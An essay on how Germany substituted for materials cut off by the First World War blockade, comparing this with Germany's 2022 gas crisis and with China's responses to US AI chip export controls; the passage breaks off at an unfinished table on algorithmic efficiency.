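Steelmakers add manganese because it combines with oxygen and sulphur, which would otherwise make the steel brittle. The manganese that stays in the steel also makes it easier to harden. They usually add it as ferromanganese, an alloy of iron with up to 80 percent manganese. Before the war Germany imported about 335,000 tonnes of rich manganese ore a year from Russia and 125,000 from India. Germany's own iron ores contained at most 18 percent manganese, as the historian Andreas Zilt explains in Vaupel's volume.

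The Verein Deutscher Eisenhüttenleute, the association of German steel engineers, had its members share the results of their trials from February 1915. The authorities ordered ferromanganese makers to cut the alloy's manganese content from 80 percent to 50 percent in July 1915, and to 30 percent in January 1916. This alone saved no manganese in steel that had to contain a fixed amount of it, because steelmakers had to add more of the weaker alloy.

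Calcium carbide could replace some of the manganese used to remove oxygen from steel. At one Dortmund steelworks, it cut the manganese needed per tonne of steel from between 4 and 6 kg to 2 kg. By August 1916 seven works with about a third of German output were using the method. The method worked only in the Thomas process, in which air blown through molten iron turns it into ordinary steel. Engineers had no comparable success with the open-hearth furnaces that made better grades.

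The army also lowered its standards for shells. It had required 1 to 1.4 percent manganese in shell steel, but by early 1917 it allowed no more than 0.6 percent in field artillery shells. A rough estimate at the time was that each reduction of 0.1 percentage points let the industry make 10 percent more shells. The army also relaxed its strength requirements, and field-gun shells had to burst into 200 pieces instead of 300.

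In August 1917 the army's artillery testing commission complained that an alarming number of shells were exploding inside gun barrels, killing or wounding crews and destroying guns. It blamed manufacturers for failing to meet even the easier standards, so low manganese was not the only cause. The army had also cut back the tests that might have caught bad shells.

Old slag provided some new manganese, but Germany got by mainly because it used much less. The Siegerland, an iron district east of Cologne, had heaps of slag with 8 to 10 percent manganese, and slag from Donawitz in Austria contained about 12 percent. Around the turn of 1917–18, monthly deliveries from Donawitz rose from 4,000 to 15,000 tonnes. Zilt's conclusion that recycled slag closed the manganese gap is doubtful, because 15,000 tonnes of Donawitz slag contained only about 1,800 tonnes of manganese. Pre-war ore imports, at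 about 50 percent manganese, had brought in some 19,000 tonnes a month. Siegerland slag and poorer German ores added to the supply from Donawitz, but Zilt himself reports that people in the industry considered the lower manganese limits and easier delivery terms the most effective measures.

Vaupel notes that steelmakers kept some of their manganese-saving methods after the war. By 1920, however, they were again buying rich foreign ore rather than relying on German ores. The association also founded and largely paid for a research institute for iron, which opened in 1917. The industry prepared for the next war partly by stockpiling, and in 1939 it had enough manganese ore for more than a year.

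### Cotton and wood pulp

Cotton is almost pure cellulose. Manufacturers treated cellulose with nitric acid to make nitrocellulose, the basis of smokeless gunpowder, which was also used in photographic film and celluloid. Wood also contains cellulose, but mills have to remove the resins, fats and lignin. Vaupel reports that German manufacturers made nitrocellulose only from wood pulp during the war. This can't be true of the first months, when they still had cotton. But wood pulp must have worked reasonably well, because they went on using it until 1924.

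Britain did not make cotton contraband until August 1915, a year into the war. One reason was the Declaration of London, an unratified 1909 agreement that Britain had partly adopted in 1914, which listed raw cotton among the goods a belligerent could never treat as contraband. American politics mattered more. British ministers needed American supplies and did not want to anger the cotton-growing South after the war closed European markets and the price of cotton collapsed. In October 1914 Britain assured the US government that cotton would stay off the contraband list. When Britain did make cotton contraband, it also arranged to buy American cotton to support the price.

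The Order in Council of March 1915 had already allowed the navy to stop cotton bound for Germany, so the August decision changed less than it seemed to. Still, German buyers had several months to bring in cotton through neutral ports while manufacturers switched to wood.

Mills also turned the pulp into paper yarn for sacks and clothing. Weitensfelder notes that in Austria-Hungary, paper textiles went mainly to civilians. Factories had planned to make much more artificial silk from wood cellulose, but lacked the chemicals and coal. Many pulp mills boiled the wood in a solution made with sulphur dioxide, so replacing cotton with pulp used up sulphur.

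### Sulphur from gypsum

Chemical firms needed sulphur mainly for sulphuric acid, which went into explosives and fertiliser. Before the war they got much of the sulphur by burning pyrites, an iron sulphide imported largely from Spain. During the war they used more German pyrites and more of the gas from zinc smelters, which roasted zinc sulphide ores. But German zinc production fell from 280,000 tonnes at the start of the war to 180,000 in 1918. Producing a tonne of zinc from such ore releases about half a tonne of sulphur, so the fall may have reduced Germany's sulphur supply by up to 50,000 tonnes a year.

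Gypsum, or calcium sulphate, was plentiful in Germany but much harder to use than pyrites. It is 19 percent sulphur, against 53 percent in pyrites, so replacing one tonne of pyrites takes almost three tonnes of gypsum. Pyrites also gives off heat as it burns, whereas gypsum has to be heated with coke to well over 1,000 °C before it releases its sulphur. Bayer worked out a process for this at Leverkusen during the war.

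BASF found a way to avoid the acid altogether in making fertiliser. Producers had made ammonium sulphate by absorbing ammonia in sulphuric acid, which took 3.5 tonnes of acid for each tonne of nitrogen. BASF combined the ammonia with carbon dioxide and let the product react with powdered gypsum:

(NH₄)₂CO₃ + CaSO₄ → (NH₄)₂SO₄ + CaCO₃

The carbon dioxide was a waste product of BASF's hydrogen plant, so the process needed neither foreign pyrites nor sulphuric acid. This helps explain why gypsum was one of the attractions of the site at Leuna.

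Farmers still ran short of copper sulphate and sulphur, which they had used to protect vines and other crops from disease, because the army had first claim on both. Vaupel writes that the lack of copper sprays led chemists to turn to chlorine and arsenic compounds. In the wet summer of 1916, potato blight helped halve the German potato crop. Copper sprays can control blight, but it isn't clear how many German potato growers would have used them in peacetime.

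### How one shortage led to another

Vaupel reproduces a chart from a 1914 textbook by the chemist Hermann Ost, which shows how a few raw materials lead to the main products of the chemical industry, often by several routes. If one raw material is missing, a manufacturer can usually take another route. Vaupel argues that manufacturers lose this flexibility when many materials are missing at once. The alternative routes may need inputs that are also scarce, and several industries may turn to the same route.

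| Missing material | Replacement | What the replacement needed | Competing uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese in steel | Calcium carbide | Coke, lime, electricity | Cyanamide, acetone, methyl rubber |
| Manganese in steel | Aluminium | Electricity | Power lines, aircraft, fuzes |
| Copper in motors | Zinc | Extra iron and electricity | Shell parts |
| Cotton | Wood pulp | Timber, sulphur, coal | Paper, clothing |
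| Pyrites | Gypsum | Coke, heat | Fertiliser |

Manganese is the clearest example. German steelmakers could use aluminium and carbide in its place, but the electrical industry wanted the aluminium to replace copper, and chemical firms wanted the carbide. If manganese had been the only material missing, steelmakers could have bought aluminium abroad and used all the carbide they wanted. They could also have saved manganese by melting ferromanganese before adding it to the steel, but this required electric furnaces, which were hard to get because they contained a lot of copper.

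Some replacements removed the need for a scarce input without making another shortage worse. Brass condenser tubes saved both copper and tin, and BASF's use of gypsum freed sulphuric acid for other purposes. Replacements that relied on coal, electricity or labour were harder to use together, because nearly every industry needed those.

Coal ran short in the winter of 1916–17, although Germany mined more of it than in 1915. According to Chancerel, production of coal and brown coal fell from 277 million tonnes in 1913 to 235 million in 1915, then rose to 253 million in 1916 and 263 million in 1917. These totals understate the loss of energy, because hard coal output was still about 12 percent below its 1913 level in 1917, and the brown coal that made up part of the difference gives much less heat per tonne.

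The immediate problem was the railways. With few imports coming through the ports, river traffic had shrunk, and trains had to carry coal farther while also supplying two fronts. The arms industry added needless journeys. Berlin factories made shells from Ruhr steel, then sent them back to the Ruhr for filling. Stations jammed in the autumn of 1916, and severe cold stopped traffic several times in January and February 1917. Coal piled up at the mines while factories elsewhere ran out of it.

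Labour was short for similar reasons. The Thyssen steelworks at Hamborn had 9,741 workers when the war began and soon lost over 4,000 of them to the army. It did not have all its blast furnaces running again until the summer of 1917. The government expanded the iron mines near Peine, in northern Germany, to get ore with 4 percent manganese. The mines more than doubled their workforce in 1917, but they still had too few workers, and half of those they had were prisoners of war.

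The Hindenburg Programme, as well as the blockade, contributed to these shortages. It demanded far more arms just as the railways were reaching their limit, and its planners had paid little attention to coal or transport. Substitution had left less spare capacity to absorb this mistake, because making aluminium, carbide and cyanamide took power, building new factories took labour, and using poorer ores took more wagons for the same amount of metal.

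In March 1917 the government appointed a coal commissar to decide how much coal each consumer received. He could not always order a factory to close, but he could refuse it coal. In the last year of the war there was not enough coal for the arms industry, the railways and households, and the War Office put military needs first.

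## Did substitution defeat the blockade?

Popular accounts of Germany's wartime chemistry often imply an argument in four steps:

1. The blockade denied Germany inputs it could not do without.
2. German scientists replaced them before stocks ran out.
3. Germany could bear the cost.
4. The blockade therefore failed.

Nitric acid for explosives fits the first two steps well, which is probably why it is the usual example. Few other inputs do, and the conclusion doesn't follow even for nitric acid.

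### Which inputs fit the argument

The first step assumes that some goods are essential. The American economist Mançur Olson, who published a study of wartime food shortages in 1963, disagreed. According to Harrison's column *Economic Warfare*, Olson concluded that only uses are essential, and that a country can generally supply a use in many ways. The German army, for example, needed nitric acid, but the nitrogen in it could come from Chile or from a coke oven. Food is a harder case, because people need calories and Germany never found a large new source of them.

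The table applies the argument to the main inputs covered so far.

| Input | Did imports stop? | Did a replacement come in time? | Who bore most of the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate for explosives | Almost completely by 1915 | Yes, by December 1915 | Farmers and the state |
| Nitrogen for farms | Almost completely by 1915 | No | People who had less to eat |
| Glycerine | Mostly, with imported fats | Yes, from 1916 | Hardly anyone |
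| Fats for food | Mostly | No | Townspeople |
| Rubber | Almost completely by 1915 | Only for a few uses, such as battery cases | Road transport |
| Copper | Mostly | Partly, but recycling and thrift did more | Households, churches, occupied countries |
| Cotton for explosives | Not until 1915 | Yes, from wood pulp | Other users of pulp |

In all three clear successes, manufacturers ended up with nearly the same substance as before, and they needed it in far smaller quantities than the country needed food. With cotton, they also had time to adjust because Britain let it through for months.

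The German army could bear the shortages better than civilians could, because it had first claim on almost everything and ran short last. Farmers and townspeople had no such protection. They put up with the shortages for four years, but in November 1918 many of them joined or accepted a revolution.

Even if Germany had replaced every input at a bearable cost, the blockade would not necessarily have failed, because a blockade can delay an enemy or raise its costs without stopping it.

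The blockade did not stop Germany from making explosives, but it caused delay. Industry took fifteen months to reach its first target for nitric acid. Throughout the war, replacements also took money, coal and labour that Germany could have used elsewhere.

*Economic Warfare* (Harrison 2023), a paper on the lessons of both world wars, concludes that modern economies are resilient under attack and that economic warfare acts slowly but is powerful in the end. Harrison regards economic and military measures as complements, so neither can replace the other. According to Kramer, the British government's main strategy for a European war before 1914 was economic pressure by naval blockade, and it rejected sending a large army to France. The blockade failed as an alternative to a large army, because Britain had to send one anyway.

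### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the price of gas rises 1 percent relative to other inputs, and firms then use 0.5 percent less gas per unit of those inputs, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is zero, firms need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a carmaker needs four wheels for each car.

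Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024), in *What if?*, use a production function in which this elasticity is constant. If the supply of all other inputs stays the same, their function simplifies to:

Y = (s × E^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output and E is the supply of the scarce input, both as shares of their original levels. s is the input's original share of costs, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1 the formula becomes Y = E^s, and when σ is zero it becomes Y = E.

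Suppose an economy loses 43 percent of an input that makes up 4 percent of its costs, so E is 0.57 and s is 0.04. The 43 percent is Fehr's estimate of the share of its nitrogen that Germany imported before the war. The 4 percent is roughly the cost share of oil, gas and coal in Germany today, and nitrogen's share in 1913 was much smaller. With an elasticity of 0.1, the exponent inside the brackets is −9, and 0.57 to the power of −9 is about 157. The sum in brackets is then 0.04 × 157 + 0.96, or about 7.3. Raising this to the power of −1/9 gives 0.80, so output falls by 20 percent.

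| Elasticity | Fall in output | Input's share of costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 87% |
| 0 | 43% | 100% |

Raising the elasticity of substitution from zero to just 0.2 removes more than four-fifths of the loss, and raising it from 0.2 to 1 removes most of the rest.

The last column can be used to check whether a forecast is plausible. When an input is scarce and hard to replace, buyers bid up its price until it takes a large share of their spending. Bachmann and colleagues argue that a forecast is suspect if it implies an absurd share. In this example, an elasticity of 0.1 already does so, because the input's share of costs would rise from 4 percent to 87 percent. At that price, buyers would have a very strong reason to look for another way of doing the job.

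Finding substitutes also takes time, so the elasticity of substitution is higher over longer periods. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, after one of the chemists who tried to make ammonia before Haber. Bachmann and colleagues cite a review of several hundred estimates of how energy users respond to prices, which in their model measures the same elasticity. For natural gas, the average is about 0.18 within the first year and 0.68 over longer periods. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) mentions a glassworks that converted a furnace from gas to oil, which it could not have done overnight.

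The elasticity is also higher for a whole economy than for a single factory. Moll and colleagues cite a 1955 result showing that firms that cannot substitute between inputs can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1. German explosives makers had almost no alternative to nitric acid, but the country could make the acid from ammonia and take the ammonia from farmers.

Nobody can measure the elasticity for Germany in 1914–1918 with any confidence. Economists usually estimate it from how much people buy as prices change, but in wartime Germany officials capped many prices and decided who received what. A factory may have used less copper because the KRA refused to allocate it any, which reveals little about how easily the factory could use something else. Black-market prices would be more informative, but sellers had good reason not to record them.

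The formula also assumes that only one input becomes scarce. Germany was losing labour, horses and transport as well as imports, so a fall in output can't be attributed to any one of these losses. Quality is a further problem, because a tonne of methyl rubber was less useful than a tonne of natural rubber.

### Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55 percent of its gas from there. On 7 March Bachmann and colleagues published an estimate that a cutoff of Russian gas would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at between 6 and 12 percent. The head of BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

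Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. German GDP grew by 1.8 percent in 2022 and shrank by 0.3 percent in 2023. The forecasts compared a cutoff with what would have happened without one, so these growth rates don't settle the argument. A better test is the joint forecast that Germany's main economic research institutes published that spring. Over the four quarters from July 2022, GDP was 1.9 percent below that forecast, and after a year the gap had reached 3 percent.

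If the loss of gas caused the whole gap, the cost was at the top of the range that Bachmann and colleagues had forecast. Some of the gap probably had other causes. They are judging their own forecast, but the rival studies' forecasts were too far from the actual outcome for this to matter much.

Moll and two colleagues, who had defended the analysis, later discussed its gaps. They think its largest omission was the effect of high energy prices on other spending. For example, households that pay more for heating buy fewer cars, and carmakers then cut production. Moll and colleagues had also expected power stations to save far more gas than the stations did.

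Germany adapted mainly by buying gas elsewhere. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the lost Russian supply equalled 41 percent of normal consumption. Additional gas from other countries, mostly Norway, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Germans also used about 20 percent less gas than usual, which covered the rest and helped to refill storage. Industry cut its use by 26 percent. Output in the most energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20 percent, but other industries hardly suffered, because they could import the materials they needed.

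BASF, one of the firms that did this, cut ammonia production at Ludwigshafen because gas there had become too expensive. It imported ammonia instead, some of it from its own plants abroad. In 1914 BASF had expanded ammonia production, also on the Rhine, because Germany could no longer import nitrate.

Policy was different too. In 2022 the German government paid households and firms a sum based on their past gas use. They still paid the full market price for each additional unit, so they saved money by using less. Hassan (2023) argues in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that good policy was crucial, because forecasts of this kind assume that price signals and incentives still work. During the First World War, price caps often removed those incentives.

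The gas crisis therefore supports the part of the popular argument that says people directly affected by a shortage tend to underestimate how well the rest of the economy can adapt. But in 2022 Germany lost one major input and could buy most of it from other suppliers. In 1914–1918 it lost dozens at once, and the blockade was designed to prevent such purchases.

### Why Germany lost the war

Historians have given five main explanations for Germany's defeat: the blockade, the demands of its own arms programme, bad food policy, the loss of trade that any war with these enemies would have caused, and defeat in battle.

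The argument that the blockade worked depends mostly on evidence of hunger. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, report that Germany's official rations fell to 1,344 kcal a day by the autumn of 1916 and to 1,100 by the summer of 1917, about half what an adult needs. In 1918 the death rate among women, few of whom died in combat, was more than 50 percent higher than in 1913, although influenza contributed to the increase.

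The historian Nicholas Lambert goes further and argues that Britain could have won quickly if it had carried out a plan approved in 1912 to wreck Germany's trade and credit at once. Broadberry and Vonyó reply that this would have damaged Britain's own economy and alienated the United States. Immediate action might have cut off cotton before German industry had learned to use wood pulp instead. It would have made less difference to nitrate supplies, because direct shipments from Chile stopped almost as soon as the war began.

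Many economic historians now put more weight on the arms programme than on the blockade. Gerd Hardach suggested that the Central Powers' economic decline owed less to the blockade than to the excessive demands of the war, and Chancerel agrees. Broadberry and Vonyó test the idea for food. They start from the estimate that Germany imported 20 percent of its food before the war and produced the rest. A 61 percent fall in imports would then have reduced total supply by about 12 percent, and a 40 percent fall in home production would have reduced it by 32 percent. On these figures, imports account for 27.6 percent of the decline in food consumption. In the published version of the study, *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War I*, Broadberry and Harrison (2026) conclude that the blockade explains at most about a quarter of the decline.

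"At most" is hard to defend because the 61 percent is the fall in all German imports by 1917, and food imports may have fallen further. Kramer's figure for 1918, when total imports were about a fifth of their pre-war volume, would raise the share to a third. If food imports had stopped completely, the share would be 38 percent.

The calculation also counts every loss on German farms as a fall in home production, even where the blockade caused it by cutting off fodder and phosphate. If those losses explain a quarter of the fall in home production, the blockade's share rises to about 46 percent. Hardach's argument still holds, because the army's demands would have done at least as much harm as the blockade. The grain figures also support him. Between 1916 and 1917, monthly production of rye and wheat fell by 282,000 tonnes, while imports of the two grains fell by only about 17,000.

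Food policy made the shortage worse. Officials capped the prices of some foods, and farmers switched to foods without caps, fed crops to their animals or sold on the black market. The government responded by controlling more products, and by 1916 there was a War Corporation for Sauerkraut. The pig slaughter of 1915 also left farmers with less manure.

Britain looked far more vulnerable than Germany. It produced only 35 percent of its food before the war, and German naval planners expected submarines to starve it within six months. Yet average consumption never fell below 3,300 kcal a day for an adult man. Britain also had extensive controls, and the government eventually bought and sold 85 percent of the nation's food. But it guaranteed farmers minimum prices and had them plough up pasture for grain and potatoes, which yield more calories per hectare than livestock. Olson developed his ideas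 about substitution partly to explain this success.

Good policy explains only part of the difference, because Britain also kept most of its imports. Ships sailed in convoys from 1917, and 99 percent of the ships in convoy arrived safely. Germany's food offices could not have arranged anything similar.

A further explanation is that Germany had gone to war with its own suppliers. Russia had provided nearly all its imported feed barley and most of its rich manganese ore, and would have stopped selling them even without a blockade. German exports in 1917 were 80 percent below their 1913 level, so Germany had little to offer the neutrals, and the falling mark made neutral goods more expensive. In February 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, which reduced neutral shipping and therefore the goods that neutral countries could pass on to Germany. It also brought the United States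 into the war. American exports to Denmark and the Netherlands in the year to June 1918 were more than 90 percent lower than two years earlier.

These losses are difficult to separate from the blockade. Without it, Germany could have replaced Russian barley with Argentine maize, at least while it could pay. War with Russia made Germany dependent on overseas suppliers, and the blockade kept it from buying from them.

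The most direct explanation is that the German army lost. Its offensives failed in the spring of 1918, the Allies began to drive it back that summer, and on 29 September Ludendorff told the government to seek an armistice. The army was short of men, horses, fuel and rubber. Its enemies had more of all of them, and American troops were arriving every month. Ludendorff did not seek an armistice for lack of nitrogen or copper. German nitrogen output was higher in 1918 than in any earlier year, and the war company for metals still had a large stock of copper.

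In *Myths of the Great War*, Harrison (2014) rejects the claim that the blockade starved Germany out of the war. But in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, he accepts that hunger was decisive in the collapse of the home front. The two views are compatible if the hunger was largely Germany's own doing. The distinction still mattered in 1939, when Hitler said he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany again.

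The blockade probably shortened the war, but it is unlikely to have won it alone. It made Germany's other problems worse, and the fighting made the blockade more damaging, because the army took the men and nitrogen that farmers needed to make up for lost imports. Broadberry and Harrison, introducing a history of economic warfare since 1688, find that economic pressure elsewhere also worked best alongside fighting power or a credible threat of it, and was ineffective without either.

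### What happened to Chile's nitrate trade

Chile stayed neutral, but nitrate made up about three-quarters of its exports, and the war reduced that trade at once. According to Chancerel, Chile exported 29 million quintals of nitrate in the last five months of 1913 and only 9.5 million in the same months of 1914. By February 1915 the price had fallen 29 percent, from 8 shillings a quintal to 5 shillings and 8 pence.

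Allied demand for explosives then more than made up for the loss of German customers, and Chile's nitrate exports reached a record in 1916. According to Bastias Saavedra, the United States' share of those exports rose from 17 percent in 1913 to 57 percent in 1918.

These purchases ended with the war, and Germany no longer needed Chilean nitrate. By 1923 the Leuna plant alone made nearly twice as much fixed nitrogen as Germany had obtained from Chile in 1913. Other countries took longer, but by the mid-1920s several had their own synthetic ammonia plants.

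Chile still sold large amounts of nitrate for most of the 1920s because world demand for fertiliser was growing. The trade collapsed when the Depression cut that demand and many former customers could make their own. In 1932 Chile exported roughly a tenth as much nitrate as in 1929.

The war probably sped this up rather than caused it. Chile was losing market share before 1914, and BASF had planned to expand in any case, though on a smaller scale.

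Suppliers of copper and natural rubber regained their German customers after the war, because the wartime replacements had cost more or worked less well. But synthetic ammonia was as good a source of nitrogen as Chilean nitrate, and it kept getting cheaper.

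## What can stand in for computing power

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and the United States has restricted the sale of these chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have responded by making weaker chips at home and looking for ways to get more out of each chip, but they have also kept using foreign ones. As with nitrate and rubber in Germany, only some of these responses are substitution.

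### What developers use compute for

Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers called parameters until the model predicts its training text well. They also need compute whenever someone uses the model, which is called inference, and researchers need it to test ideas before committing to a large training run. According to *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, more compute for training and inference is what fundamentally lets capabilities advance, though algorithms and data matter too.

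By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish training the model in 17 days.

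Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. After 30 trillion tokens, the example model would have used as much compute for inference as for training. A hundred million people each using 10,000 tokens a day would reach that point in a month.

A country short of chips may therefore still be able to train one large model. The shortage is more likely to limit how many people can use the model and how many ideas researchers can test. A company can also put most of its chips into training, which transfers the shortage to its customers.

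Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This overstates the capacity of chips with slow memory or poor software, which spend more of their time waiting for data.

### American controls in late 2026

The central requirement dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company will use them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, confirmed in guidance in May that this still applied.

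In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had allowed officials to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers. In May the US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance. But the news site Forkast reports that the deals stalled while the companies waited for Chinese regulators to clear them, so China's own government caused part of the country's chip shortage in 2026.

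The Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the new rule limits chip sales to overseas data centres, makes operators check who owns or controls their customers, and requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, too late to have affected any model on sale in early December.

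Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China has about 10 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022, including chips made in China, and that the United States has 72 percent. Epoch AI's other estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its estimate for Google alone is around 5 million.

The controls caused only part of this difference. American companies also had far more money to spend. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they might not have been able to buy nearly as many as the American companies did.

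### Domestic chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI compares its Ascend chips with Nvidia's. The first two rows of the table give estimates of 2026 production. The next three compare Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, at assumed prices, and the last compares the manufacturing processes available to each company.

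| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total capacity in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed (10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much compute. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too, so the comparison understates China's output. But Nvidia isn't the only American supplier either. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped chips it makes for Google with the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

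Huawei's chip trails by less when price is taken into account. Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of inference. Nvidia's better software widens its advantage in practice.

The export controls affect Huawei's production as well as its purchases. They deny China the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. Larger processing dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) can compensate, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei made the dies smaller in the 950, which has two of about 400 mm², compared with two of about 665 mm² in the previous model.

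A simple calculation suggests why. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of the larger dies would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones. With the smaller dies, Huawei would get about 70 percent more working silicon from each wafer, but each chip would have less processing power.

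Memory is a tighter limit than processing dies. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping its own from a source it had not named. About half of Huawei's chips in 2026, the 950PR model, probably do without HBM. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei designed it for the part of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, because slow memory does less harm there than when the model writes its answer.

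Epoch AI estimates that another third of the 1.5 million chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. It expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This takes more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a server with actual H100s needs about 1.3 per chip. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

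Chinese chips can still train large models. The food-delivery company Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If each chip were half as fast as an H100 and the software kept it just as busy, such a cluster could finish the 17-day training run described earlier in about a week. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for domestic ones is unstable and poorly documented, but accepts that they can use domestic chips at extra cost.

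Huawei expects its chip sales to grow by 60 percent in 2026, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* from Tom's Hardware.

Sales of foreign chips on the scale some have proposed would far exceed this output. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would be over three times Huawei's 2026 output. The council also claims, less convincingly, that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

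### More efficient algorithms

A better algorithm is a substitute process, because it gives the same result with less compute. Researchers express its value as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches the old one with a tenth of the compute, the gain is tenfold.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They gave the yearly gain as 2.83-fold, although 22,000-fold over eleven years works out at about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the sources of this gain. They removed improvements from a small model, first one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain individually, and all those tested gave a 7.9-fold gain together. Even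 with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain was below 100-fold.

The rest seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of various sizes using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, they estimated that switching to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. If each doubling counts equally, 88 percent of the gain depended on scale.

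The headline figures therefore overstate how well algorithms can replace chips. A developer with little compute gains less from the same discovery. It may also miss the discovery, because a method that works very well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters, however, so their figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. Few researchers have tried to find the best way to scale up LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage may look larger than it is. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another estimate equates the gain from this reasoning with a tenfold increase in training compute, but these models also need much more compute for inference.

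*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of dependence on scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the paper's model, if algorithm quality and training compute are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until compute rises too. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If so, researchers who expect a shortage might find better small-scale methods than the historical record suggests.

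The table shows how long algorithmic progress would take to make up for a lack of compute at three rates. The lowest rate comes from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of perhaps 20-fold progress over a decade for very small training runs. Chinese developers train on a far larger scale, so the other two rates are more relevant to them.

| Yearly gain | With a tenth of the compute | With a twenty-fifth of the compute |
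|---|---|---|
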